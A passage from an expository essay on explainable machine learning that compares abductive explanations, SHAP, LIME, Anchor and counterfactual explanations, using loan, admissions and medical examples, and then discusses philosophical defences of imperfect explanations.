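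Such a statement can't be false of the model, because a set that allows even one exception doesn't meet the definition. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) points out that sufficiency is a property of the whole classifier, while the explanation is local because the applicant actually has those values. The explanation therefore doesn't rely on a neighbourhood where it is approximately right. {C} can't be wrong about the model, yet it isn't the whole model, so abductive explanations are the clearest counterexample to the claim that explanations must be wrong. Rudin's equality holds only for the whole collection of abductive explanations, which for all denials are {C} and {A, B} and together make up the complete loan rule.

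### Dropping features one at a time

Checking "C alone is enough" by running the model on every case isn't practical when there are many features. Ignatiev and colleagues instead use a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of constraints and can prove that none exist. The analyst writes the model as constraints, fixes the applicant's values for the features in S, and requires a different prediction. Any input the solver finds is a counterexample, and if it proves that there is none, S is sufficient.

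To find a minimal set, the algorithm starts with all the applicant's features and tries to drop each in turn, keeping a feature only if dropping it would let the prediction change. For the applicant with all three problems, it drops A, because B and C still guarantee denial. It then drops B but has to keep C, so it returns {C}. If it tries C first, it drops C but has to keep A and B, so it returns {A, B}. One pass is enough because adding features never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so a feature that had to be kept is still needed after others are dropped.

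Shih and colleagues convert the classifier into a decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions that gives the same answer as the classifier for every input, and read the explanations from the diagram. One example is a university admissions model with four features: work experience, first application, entrance exam and grades. The model multiplies probabilities and admits anyone whose result is at least 50%. For an applicant with all four features in her favour, work experience and good grades are enough for admission, although the model contains no such rule. Their table of all sixteen cases shows that two sets of three features are also enough.

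Both approaches need access to the model itself, whereas LIME needs only its outputs. If a model is secret, only its owner can provide the guarantee. The proof also applies to the constraints translated from the model, so if the translation treats a network's rounded arithmetic as exact, the proof could be wrong about the network's behavior in a borderline case.

### How often popular explanations fail the test

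A solver can also check explanations from other methods. Anchor, by the inventors of LIME, explains a prediction with a short rule. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) quotes their definition, under which "changes to the rest of the feature values of the instance do not matter". Taken literally, this defines a sufficient set.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, tested it on boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees. They counted how often the solver found an input that fitted the explanation but got a different prediction:

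| Dataset | LIME explanations that fail | Anchor explanations that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Income (adult) | 61.3% | 80.5% |
| Lending | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Recidivism | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| COMPAS data | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| German credit | 85.3% | 99.7% |

In a smaller example, a model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchor's explanation is that the animal has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the same dataset also has none of these, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The solver's repaired explanation has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

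In these failure rates, a single counterexample anywhere in the space of inputs counts as a failure, so one of Anchor's rules can fail and still give the right prediction for most inputs. Anchor only looks for rules that hold for a high share of inputs. LIME wasn't designed to produce sufficient sets, and Ignatiev and colleagues had to set the number of features it returned. Users still can't simply rely on the share Anchor reports, because a formal analysis cited in *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (2024) found Anchor's accuracy estimates unrealistically high.

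The results for lending and German credit differ so much partly because the German credit model needs much longer explanations. On the lending data, guaranteed explanations averaged 1.4 features and Anchor's averaged 1.3. On German credit, guaranteed explanations averaged 9.0 of the 21 features, or 6.3 when the solver looked for the shortest, but Anchor's averaged 2.2, which could hardly have been sufficient.

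### Shapley scores for irrelevant features

A feature is irrelevant to a prediction, in the logical sense, if it appears in none of the abductive explanations. SHAP can still give it a high score. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, have an example with two features, which works just as well with interest rates. Suppose a bank's model charges these rates, and the four kinds of applicant are equally common:

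| | Rents | Owns a home |
|---|---|---|
| Has a guarantor | 8% | 8% |
| No guarantor | 10% | 2% |

An applicant with a guarantor rents her home and gets 8%. Her guarantor settles the rate, and renting makes no difference to her. The average rate is 7% overall, 8% for people with a guarantor, and 9% for people who rent. With two features, each Shapley score is the average of two changes:

- guarantor: ½(8 − 7) + ½(8 − 9) = 0
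- renting: ½(9 − 7) + ½(8 − 8) = 1

So the only feature that matters for her rate, the guarantor, scores zero, and the irrelevant one accounts for the whole difference from the average. The guarantor scores zero because learning about it raises her expected rate if the bank knows nothing else, but lowers it by the same amount if the bank already knows that she rents.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features and found that in 62% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. But each function has sixteen inputs, and by their counts this happened for at most 10% of the roughly one million pairs of function and input. An irrelevant feature had the largest score for less than 0.2%. The percentages cover all possible functions, not trained models, so they don't show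 how often SHAP misleads users in practice. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the problem exists for any number of yes-or-no features, and Létoffé and colleagues extend the result to smooth models with numerical outputs.

Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values are "fundamentally flawed" for explanation. They quote an early advocate's claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a score of zero. Mathematically, this holds for a feature that never changes the expected output, whichever other features are known. Renting does change the expected output, because it matters for people without a guarantor. The scores are therefore calculated correctly, but they don't rank features by their role in deciding this case.

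In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) propose keeping Shapley's formula but basing it on sufficiency instead of averages. In the simplest version, a set of features counts as 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. The guarantor then scores 1 and renting scores 0. For the loan applicant with all three problems, C scores 2/3 and A and B score 1/6 each. This ranking is sensible, but she can no longer tell from it that A and B together are enough for denial.

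### Which models can a solver handle?

The amount of work depends heavily on the kind of model. With the point-adding software, the analyst can test a set of features by giving every other feature the value that most favours the opposite decision and adding up the points once. With a decision tree, the analyst only needs to check whether the fixed values rule out every endpoint with the opposite answer. The resulting explanation can be shorter than the tree's own path to the decision, which may include tests the prediction doesn't need.

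No known method can quickly test whether a set of features is sufficient for every neural network, and probably none exists. A network can encode any puzzle made of logical conditions, so a fast test would also solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. Solvers often do much better than the worst case, but each neuron typically adds another yes-or-no choice to the search. Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder still, because it can take exponentially many solver calls, while the drop-one algorithm makes only one per feature.

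In their first experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues used networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. For data with 9 to 32 features, finding a minimal explanation took less than a second on average. For images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, it took 53 seconds, even though the network only had to tell two digits apart. The search for a smallest explanation never finished within an hour.

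*VeriX* (2022) applies verifiers, which are solvers specialised for neural networks, to deeper networks. Its guarantee is weaker because it covers only limited changes to the pixels outside the explanation. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) first tests a candidate explanation on a smaller, simplified network, built so that any guarantee also holds for the original, and adds detail only if the test fails. This cut computing time by 41% on handwritten digits, 36% on small colour photographs and 56% on traffic signs, and produced smaller explanations. But the work can grow exponentially with network size, so halving the time makes only slightly larger networks feasible. The images tested are still tiny, and language models with billions of weights are far too large for these methods.

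### Long explanations, and several for one prediction

Even a guaranteed explanation may be too large to help a reader. The average minimal explanation contained 64% of the pixels, or about 500, for the handwritten digits and 60% of the features for the tables. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) mentions a general criticism of this approach, that reasons can become too large to comprehend when there are many variables.

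The explanation a reader sees also depends on the arbitrary order in which features are dropped. When Ignatiev and colleagues dropped pixels starting from the top left corner, the explanation for a handwritten 3 consisted mostly of the bottom of the picture. It changed when they started far from the centre, or with the dark pixels. All of these explanations are equally true, so an organisation can choose the one that suits it. A bank could tell the applicant with all three problems about her short history and past default, and not mention her missed payment. She would need the full list of explanations to know what to change, because a change must break every one of them to reverse the denial. That list can be exponentially long.

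A short explanation doesn't necessarily mean the model is good. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four networks to predict a US congressman's party from sixteen votes and explained the prediction for one Republican. The networks' explanations used three to five votes, whereas an earlier Bayesian model's used nine. The researchers suggest that networks may generalise better. But if three votes are enough to guarantee the prediction, the network gives the same answer for all 8,192 combinations of the other thirteen, including ones no politician would cast. It may be ignoring votes that should change its answer.

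### Inputs that cannot occur

The guarantee covers every combination of feature values, including impossible ones. If the only counterexample to a short explanation is a person who can't exist, the solver adds a condition that has no practical benefit. Researchers therefore sometimes give the solver background knowledge that excludes such inputs. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) uses rules extracted from data. The rules excluded some of the counterexamples, so more explanations passed the check, usually over 80% of SHAP's, over 60% of Anchor's and over 40% of LIME's.

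But excluding inputs can bring back the error of the surrogate that blamed a penalty interest rate for refusals the bank based only on missed payments. If the solver has to consider every combination of features, the penalty rate can't appear in an abductive explanation, because the model ignores it and the prediction is guaranteed without it. If the analyst adds a rule that penalty rates and missed payments always occur together, as they do in the bank's files, "she pays a penalty rate" becomes a guaranteed but misleading explanation of the refusal. So background knowledge should rule out only combinations that are impossible by definition, not every combination missing from the data.

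### Settling for 95%

Another way to shorten explanations is to allow some exceptions. A probabilistic abductive explanation is a set of feature values that, when held fixed, keeps the prediction the same with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, as the other features vary at random. Even if it is true that 95% of applicants with these values are refused, an applicant can no longer be sure that she would still be refused if her other features changed.

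The exact calculation is harder than for a strict guarantee, because a solver has to count counterexamples instead of stopping at the first one. If the model is an arbitrary logical circuit, deciding whether any set of a given size reaches the threshold is complete for the class NP^PP, which combines a search over sets with a count of inputs.

The drop-one algorithm also stops being reliable, because adding a feature can lower the probability. Take the loan applicant whose only problem is C, with all eight combinations equally likely and a threshold of 60%. If the algorithm tries to drop C first, only one of the two remaining combinations leads to denial, so it keeps C. It then drops A and B and returns {C}. But the empty set also meets the threshold, because the model denies five of the eight combinations, or 62.5%. Such an explanation may therefore contain little information if the threshold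 is low.

Estimating the probability for one given set is comparatively easy. An analyst who runs the model on 1,000 random inputs that share the applicant's values on S gets an estimate with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, however many features there are.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, use sampling to judge whole explanation methods. They define two measures:

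- Consistency is the probability that two inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction.
- Sufficiency is the probability that an input gets the same prediction as another whose explanation is true of it, even if its own explanation is different.

If a method explains that a model labeled a photograph "savannah" because it contains a zebra, sufficiency requires the model to give the same label to other pictures with zebras, even one whose label the method explains by a baobab tree. Abductive explanations always meet this requirement, so their sufficiency is 1 for any population of inputs.

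To estimate either measure, Dasgupta and colleagues take a sample of inputs with their predictions and explanations. For consistency, they calculate, for each input, the share of other inputs with the same explanation that got the same prediction. For sufficiency, they calculate this share among the other inputs the explanation applies to. They then average the results across the sample. Neither estimate requires running the model on invented inputs, so a consumer group could estimate the consistency of a bank's explanations from the letters it sends.

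But this works only if explanations recur. Dasgupta and colleagues tested the estimator with decision trees that served as both model and explanation, so the true value was 1. With 2,048 endpoints, the estimate took 4,300 inputs to reach 0.9. They also prove that if every explanation is unique, no finite sample can distinguish a method that scores 1 from one that scores 0.5. In an experiment with film reviews, highlighting every word scored 0 on both measures, although its true score was 1. A solver, by contrast, can prove that an explanation is sufficient even if no other input receives it.

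The measures also depend on the population. When Dasgupta and colleagues split census data into two groups with different shares of high earners, Anchor was the most consistent method in one group and SHAP in the other.

A high consistency score is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the computation. SHAP has perfect consistency in theory, because its scores and a fixed average add up to the output, so identical scores imply identical outputs. Yet it can give a score of zero to the only feature that matters. A bank that gave one false reason for every refusal and a different false reason for every approval would also be perfectly consistent.

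### What a sufficient set leaves out

An applicant's star sign is not a sufficient explanation, because applicants with the same sign get different decisions. But whether an explanation is sufficient depends only on the model's outputs. The rule "(A and B) or C" and the software that adds up points have the same abductive explanations, so a reader can't determine from them which of the two the bank uses.

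The model that classified the pit viper shows how much this can matter. It has seven trees, each of which tests one feature and produces the score for one class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. The reptile tree tests only whether the animal is venomous, giving 0.029 if it is and −0.0445 if it isn't. The guaranteed explanation has six conditions, including ones about feathers and a tail, but none about venom. Those conditions put every other class's score below −0.05, so the model would classify the animal as a reptile with or without venom. A reader might conclude that the model treats a tail as evidence for reptiles, but a tail only lowers the score for amphibians.

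## Do counterfactual explanations escape the charge of unfaithfulness?

A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the prediction, whereas an abductive explanation gives facts that were enough for the prediction. An example of a counterfactual is "with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000, you would have got the loan". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals for people who want to understand an automated decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. They argue that people can do all three without a description of how the model works internally.

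The bank can check the statement by changing the income in the application to £45,000, leaving everything else as it was, and running the model once. If the model approves the application, the statement is true, however complicated the model is. And because only the income changed, the model must use income. A surrogate can attribute the refusal to a penalty interest rate that the model ignores, but a counterfactual that changed only the penalty rate would fail this check.

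Analysts have to check a counterfactual explanation on the model itself. If they find the change by searching a surrogate and never try it on the model, the explanation may be false. A refused applicant usually can't run the model, so she has to rely on the bank or an auditor to check the explanation.

### Searching for the smallest change

Many changes would reverse a refusal, including absurdly large ones, so Wachter and colleagues look for a small one. Their method solves

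min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real applicant, x′ is an invented one, and y′ is the output she wants. The first term is the squared gap between the model's output for x′ and y′. The second is the distance between the two applicants. The number λ sets how much the gap matters compared with the distance, and the program raises it step by step until the output is close enough to y′. The optimisation software that trains a model by adjusting its weights on fixed data can also run this search, by adjusting the input while the weights stay fixed.

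For the distance, Wachter and colleagues add up the change in each feature divided by how much that feature typically varies:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of feature k from its median in the data. If the MAD is $10,000 for income and two years for time in a job, a $5,000 raise and one more year in the job each add 0.5 to the total distance. Minimizing a sum of absolute differences also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

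Running the model once on the changed input proves that the change works, but not that it is the smallest that would. The search for the smallest change can stop at a local minimum, where no slight adjustment helps even though a very different change would be smaller. Wachter and colleagues restart the search from random points and keep the best result, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Proving that no smaller change works generally requires a solver, as abductive explanations do.

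### Minimal changes and abductive explanations

With yes-or-no features, an analyst can list every minimal change, meaning one that stops working if any part of it is left out. The loan model that denies if (A and B) or C gives these:

| Applicant | Minimal changes that reverse the decision | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C all true | {A, C} and {B, C} | {C} and {A, B} |
| only A and B true | {A} and {B} | {A, B} |
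| only C true | {C} | {C} |
| none true | {C} and {A, B} | {A, C} and {B, C} |

The applicant with only problems A and B gets the loan if she fixes either one. If she had all three problems, she would have to fix C and either A or B.

The abductive explanations in each row are the minimal sets that share a feature with every minimal change. In the first row, C is in both changes, so {C} is one such set. {A, B} is the other, since A is in the first change and B is in the second. The rule holds because if a set of facts guarantees the refusal, any change that reverses the refusal has to alter at least one of them. And if every reversing change alters something in the set, changing only facts outside the set can't reverse the refusal, so the set guarantees the refusal. Likewise, the minimal changes are the minimal sets that share a feature with every abductive explanation.

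*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) established this duality for machine-learning models, and *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) traces it to earlier work by Reiter. The duality concerns only which features change, but for a feature like income, a counterfactual also has to give the new value.

The complete list of minimal changes therefore determines every abductive explanation of a decision, but a single change does not. Suppose the bank tells the applicant with all three problems that she would get the loan without A and C. She now knows the model's answer for two of the eight kinds of applicant, which leaves 64 of the 256 possible models. If she also knows that the change is minimal, she can work out two more answers, leaving 16 models. The explanation "C alone is enough for denial" also leaves 16 models, but a different set. She still doesn't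 know that C alone guarantees a refusal, or that fixing B and C would also have worked.

### Choosing among true answers

The bank has to decide which of the true statements to give her. Rudin objects in an appendix that the bank should suggest the change that is easiest for this person, but nobody can know in advance which change that is. One applicant might find it easiest to reduce her debt by $5,000 and raise her savings by half, while another would rather find a job that pays $500 more a week. The bank would have to ask people how hard each change would be for them, and their answers could change once they tried to follow the advice. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, add that a lender could tailor its advice only by collecting data about people's health, families and plans, which would intrude on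 their privacy.

This objection is about usefulness, since both pieces of advice are true. But the choice is partly arbitrary even before anyone's costs come into it. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grade average and entrance exam score. For one white student with a below-average prediction, they asked what would have produced an average one, using three measures of distance:

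| | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| The student's real values | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared differences, not scaled | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

All three answers describe the network's behaviour correctly, but no student could act on the first, because American grade averages normally stop at about 4. On images, the same kind of search can find a change that flips the label but is too slight for people to see, so the resulting counterfactual, though true, explains almost nothing to a human reader.

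A true counterfactual can also leave out what matters most. For the two Black students in the example, the counterfactual included becoming white, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. The white students' counterfactuals left race unchanged, so they would have seen no sign of this. Wachter and colleagues warn that when a counterfactual leaves a feature unchanged, this is not evidence that the model doesn't use it. Barocas and colleagues see a particular danger in searching for the features that are easiest to change, because an applicant refused largely because of race could be given advice about savings. A lender can also choose which outcome to explain. If it tells a borrower how to qualify for a high-interest loan, she may never learn that a different change would have got her a low rate.

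### When other features don't stay the same

Counterfactuals assume that all other features stay the same, but people can rarely change just one. Barocas and colleagues use the example of income and time in a job. Suppose a bank adds an applicant's income in thousands of dollars to twice her years in her current job, and approves totals of at least 60. She earns $50,000 and has been in her job for three years, so her total is 56. The bank tells her, correctly, that she would have got the loan with an income of $54,000. She then takes a new job at $55,000, but her years in the job drop to zero and her total falls to 55. If she had stayed another year and got a $2,000 raise, she would have reached 60.

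Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that a counterfactual can change several features together to describe a more realistic case. They leave out a causal model of how features affect one another because such models are difficult to build and to explain to the public. They also point out that someone checking her file for mistakes doesn't need a causal model. If the bank recorded her income wrongly, correcting it doesn't change her years in the job.

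A counterfactual also shows the model's output at only one point. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people who have been in their job for two to four years but not those who have stayed for five or more. An applicant with one year who is told that two would have been enough may wait until she has five and be refused again. She reasonably inferred that more is better, but nothing in the explanation supported that. Developers can make this inference safe by constraining the model to be monotonic, so that moving further in the recommended direction never makes the outcome worse.

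### Counterfactuals without data behind them

In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) worry about counterfactuals that fall in a region where the model has learned nothing. They call a counterfactual justified if one can move gradually from it to a correctly classified training example without the prediction changing. An unjustified counterfactual is in an isolated pocket that the model created without any such example.

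Laugel and colleagues measured how common these pockets are by sampling points around each test case, out to the nearest correctly classified training example of the other class. For a random forest trained on ProPublica's recidivism data, 81% of test cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby, and on average 27% of the counterfactuals around a case were unjustified. On Boston housing data, the figures were 63% and 16% for a random forest, and 29% and 6% for a support vector classifier, which separates classes with a smooth boundary.

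Methods for generating counterfactuals produced unjustified ones less often than these figures suggest. Laugel and colleagues tested three methods on the highest-risk cases, where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On the recidivism data, 94% to 98% of the counterfactuals the methods generated were still justified. The lowest share on any dataset was 63%.

An unjustified counterfactual is still true of the model, which does give the other answer at that point. An engineer would want to see it, because the pocket it lies in is probably a fault. A doctor would be wrong to treat it as medical knowledge, as Laugel and colleagues warn, but the error would be in reading a statement about the model as a statement about the world.

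### Advice that expires

Laugel and colleagues also compare a random forest and a support vector classifier that are both 78% accurate on the same test data but have questionable regions in different places. A counterfactual from one model's questionable region can be false of the other model, and their accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. Rudin suspects that there are often many models for the same data that are almost equally accurate but predict differently.

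In the bank's files, for example, missed payments and penalty rates always occur together, so a model that refuses people for missed payments and one that refuses them for penalty rates give the same answer on every file. The explanation "You would have got the loan if you had not missed the payment and everything else had been the same" is true of the first model but false of the second. The bank could not learn from any test on these files which model will treat the applicant better next time.

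Barocas and colleagues point out that lenders routinely retrain their credit-scoring models when the economy or borrowers' behaviour changes, and that the explanations themselves may change how borrowers behave. They don't measure how often the advice fails. Retraining doesn't make the original statement about the old model false, but the applicant wanted to know how to get a loan in the future. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could freeze the model for her, or agree by contract to approve her if she makes the change within a set period. She could then rely on that promise, but the lender might have to lend on terms it no longer thinks are sound.

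### Opposite advice for similar people

Even if the model never changes, two nearly identical people can get opposite advice. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that this is sometimes unavoidable. An explanation provides recourse if it points towards a change that achieves what the user wants, whenever such a change is within her reach. It is robust if a tiny difference in the input never changes it abruptly. For some models, including some whose output varies smoothly, no explanation method can have both properties.

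One of their examples is a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person stands out from the background, meaning that the squared difference between the person's average brightness and the background's exceeds a threshold. The user can adjust the background only by a limited amount. If it is clearly darker than she is, only darkening it further will work, and if it is clearly lighter, only lightening it will. If the two are nearly equal, either will work. If advice to darken is a negative number and advice to lighten is a positive one, robust advice must pass through zero as the background goes from dark to light. At zero, the advice is to change nothing, which is useless to someone whose picture was rejected.

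Attribution methods can fail in this way. For one rejected picture, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients scored every pixel zero, and the maps from LIME and SHAP were also flat, so none showed the user what to do. The nearest counterfactual always provides recourse if any is within reach, so it fails on robustness instead. Its advice switches abruptly from "darken" to "lighten", although both instructions are correct.

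The conflict disappears if the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two accepted inputs stays inside it. Linear models meet this condition, so the nearest accepted input is unique and changes gradually as the applicant's input changes. When the region isn't convex, Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving people the whole set of directions that would work.

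### What counterfactuals leave unsaid

Wachter and colleagues don't claim that counterfactual explanations describe the model's computation. Like abductive explanations, counterfactuals depend only on the model's outputs, so two programs that always give the same answers have all the same counterfactuals, even if they compute those answers differently. A minimal counterfactual shows none of the steps in the computation, but it can still reveal more about them than an accurate surrogate does, because every feature it changes makes a difference to the output and so must be one the model uses.

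So Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong fails for any counterfactual that someone has tested on the model. Her complaint that explanations leave out too much still applies, and it matters more here because the bank decides what to leave out, and its interests may differ from the applicant's. If the bank used a short public rule, the applicant could work out every change that would get her the loan and choose the one that suits her. A bank with a black box could offer something similar by giving her many counterfactuals or letting her try out changes on the model. But Barocas and colleagues point out that this would eventually risk revealing the model, and counterfactuals appeal to businesses partly because they keep it secret.

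## Can an imperfect explanation still give understanding?

A counterfactual tested on the model and a guaranteed sufficient set are both true of that model. LIME's linear models and most surrogates are wrong about some inputs, so their defenders need a different answer to Rudin. Some philosophers of science accept that these explanations are partly false but deny that this is a defect in itself. Scientists also explain things with models they know to be false, and people learn from those models.

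### Useful falsehoods

The usual example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas through a constant R. To derive it, physicists pretend that molecules take up no space and don't attract each other. No such molecules exist, but a student who learns the law still comes to understand something about gases.

Fleisher adds a more extreme example. Vampire bats feed regurgitated blood to bats that found no food that night, which is puzzling if natural selection rewards competition. Biologists explain this with a repeated game in which both players do better in the long run by returning favours. Their model falsely assumes that the bat population is infinite and reproduces asexually. These assumptions remove the effects of chance and sexual inheritance, which would otherwise obscure the long-term benefit of sharing.

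Philosophers call a deliberate falsehood like this an idealisation. Fleisher uses the idea to answer what he calls the rationalization objection, his reconstruction of the case against post-hoc explanations. He accepts that explanation models work differently from the black box and don't always match its outputs. But he rejects the conclusion that they probably provide little understanding, because the gas law has similar faults and still helps us understand gases.

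Many falsehoods are just mistakes, so Fleisher looks for signs that a falsehood is useful. An idealisation makes a model simple enough to follow. It can also show that a factor doesn't matter by giving it an obviously false value. For example, the gas law sets the forces between molecules to zero, and a competent reader will realise from this that those forces make hardly any difference. An idealisation can also suppress factors that do matter, as in the bat model, so that one causal pattern stands out.

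Fleisher finds all of this in LIME. Its linear models are short, its pictures grey out regions with little influence, and it focuses on small changes to the input, the ones an applicant is most likely to manage. In an example he takes from Ribeiro and colleagues, LIME showed that a classifier was using snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. An engineer who learns this understands something important about the classifier, even if LIME's linear model mispredicts some of the classifier's outputs.

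Fleisher treats these signs as evidence, not as strict conditions, because a bad model can also be simple. His comparison is weakest for flagging. Physicists don't conclude from the gas law that molecules exert no forces, because they know otherwise. A doctor who sees that LIME has greyed out half of an x-ray has no such knowledge of the network, so she will conclude that it ignored that half. If the network did use it, she will be misled.

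### Knowing where the law fails

Physicists also know when not to use the ideal gas law. The van der Waals equation corrects for the size of molecules and the attraction between them. For carbon dioxide at 27 °C, the two formulas differ by about 0.4% near atmospheric pressure. At a density where the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 50 bar, the van der Waals equation gives about 40. A physicist can therefore use the simpler law at low pressure and switch to the van der Waals equation as the pressure rises.

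In *SIDEs*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan attributes the gas law's success mainly to its audience, who know enough physics to see where the idealisations lie. Many people who receive explanations of machine-learning models know little about how those models work. Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To reduce computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km and nitrogen from farms as spreading much farther. Anyone who used it to compare the two would have blamed farms too much, and the simplification was later dropped.

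Sullivan tests explanations against a standard called minimalist idealisation, which allows an explanation to distort only things that make no difference to the outcome. One check is whether the explanation model and the black box give the same output on every input. Another is to remove the features the explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the black box still makes the same decision.

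The surrogate "deny if C" shows how the two checks differ. Its output differs from that of the bank's rule, "(A and B) or C", for only one of the eight kinds of applicant. But it treats A and B as irrelevant, which is correct only for the four kinds with a recent missed payment (C), whom the model refuses whatever A and B are. For the other four, changing A and B can change the decision. So by Sullivan's standard, "deny if C" is a legitimate idealisation for half the kinds of applicant and fails for the rest.

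Sullivan doubts that the popular methods meet the standard. In one comparison she cites, the best method reached only about 85% agreement with the black box, and LIME often did worse. She knows of no experiment on the removal test. Ignatiev and colleagues' solver comes close by letting every feature outside the explanation vary, and many of LIME's explanations failed that strict test. Sullivan also considers a looser version that tolerates some exceptions. She thinks it could suit an engineer looking for bugs, but not a user who wants the actual reason for a decision.

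Fleisher concedes that explanation methods often disagree and that successful uses may be rare at present. He claims only that nothing in principle prevents these methods from giving understanding. He also sets a stricter standard for explanations given to the people Rudin worries about most. If a bank justifies a refusal by saying that the applicant's income was too low, he writes, it had better be true that her income drove the decision. The idealisation defence therefore doesn't excuse giving her a false reason.

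### What the reader can do with it

Whether a falsehood matters depends on what the reader needs to understand. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez argues that the purpose of an explanation is to make a model or decision understandable to its stakeholders. He adds that researchers who haven't said what understanding is have no well-defined goal. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose defining understanding in terms of human abilities. Fleisher's account is similar, since he counts people as grasping an explanation only if they can use the information in it.

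On these accounts, someone who understands why a bank refused her should have some ability to predict which changes would have helped, not just a feeling of insight. Bilodeau and colleagues found SHAP scores to be little better than chance for such predictions, so a surrogate that is wrong for 2% of applicants may give people more understanding than a list of correctly calculated scores.

Sullivan adds that an explanation can succeed for one purpose and fail for another. She thinks it is acceptable for a lender to give advice that leaves out the main reason for a refusal, if the lender makes clear that the advice doesn't explain the decision.

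### Trusting the record instead

Doctors may not need to understand a model at all. According to reliabilism, a theory in the philosophy of knowledge, a reliable process can justify a belief even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that if an algorithm reliably detects skin cancer, a doctor is justified in believing its results without knowing how it works. They also doubt that an explanation would help, because a heat map comes from a second algorithm, which the doctor would also need a reason to trust.

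This is a fair criticism of explanation methods that nobody has checked. But an analyst can read a small decision tree in full and count how often it disagrees with the black box. A reliabilist should accept that record of the tree's reliability as evidence.

Durán and Jongsma don't claim that a justified belief determines what to do, because a doctor who rightly believes a diagnosis still has to decide whether to treat. In *Response to our reviewers*, they acknowledge that most of the controversy was about whether reliability can replace transparency.

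Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that an algorithm can be reliable in one place and period but not in another. In their example, a toxic factory raises the cancer risk in an area, so an algorithm is right to diagnose serious cancer whenever a resident's scan is ambiguous. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the algorithm may still make the same diagnosis, leading surgeons to remove tumours that would never have become dangerous. Overtreatment is hard to notice in individual patients, and Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal it. They admit that doctors used aspirin long before anyone understood how it works, but aspirin's mechanism stays the same, while many algorithms change as they receive new data.

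A good record can also hide failures on unusual cases. A model that is right about 97% of 10,000 patients makes 300 errors. If 50 of the patients have a rare condition and the model is wrong about all of them, its overall accuracy can still be 97%. Measuring accuracy separately for patients with the condition would reveal the problem, but only if someone thought to do so and had enough cases.

Even a rough explanation could make up for this weakness. If it correctly showed that the algorithm relied on the patient's address, a doctor who knew that the factory had closed could discount the diagnosis. But the explanation would have to be right about unusual cases, and a surrogate fitted mostly to typical patients may well be wrong about them too.

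### From the model to the world

Scientists often explain a model to learn about the thing it predicts. In earlier work on opaque models, Sullivan argued that uncertainty about the link between a model and the world limits this understanding more than the model's complexity does. With a suitable link, a network can give a "how-possibly" explanation, which identifies possible causes without establishing that they are the real ones.

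In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that a faithful explanation of a reliable model still doesn't show how the world works. A model is reliable if its predictions match the outcomes, and an explanation is faithful if it matches the model. Researchers can establish both without comparing how the model works with how the phenomenon works.

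One of their examples is a set of networks that detected COVID-19 in chest x-rays. Saliency maps correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that distinguish left from right, and researchers confirmed this by swapping markers between images. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so the markers helped the networks predict the diagnosis. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

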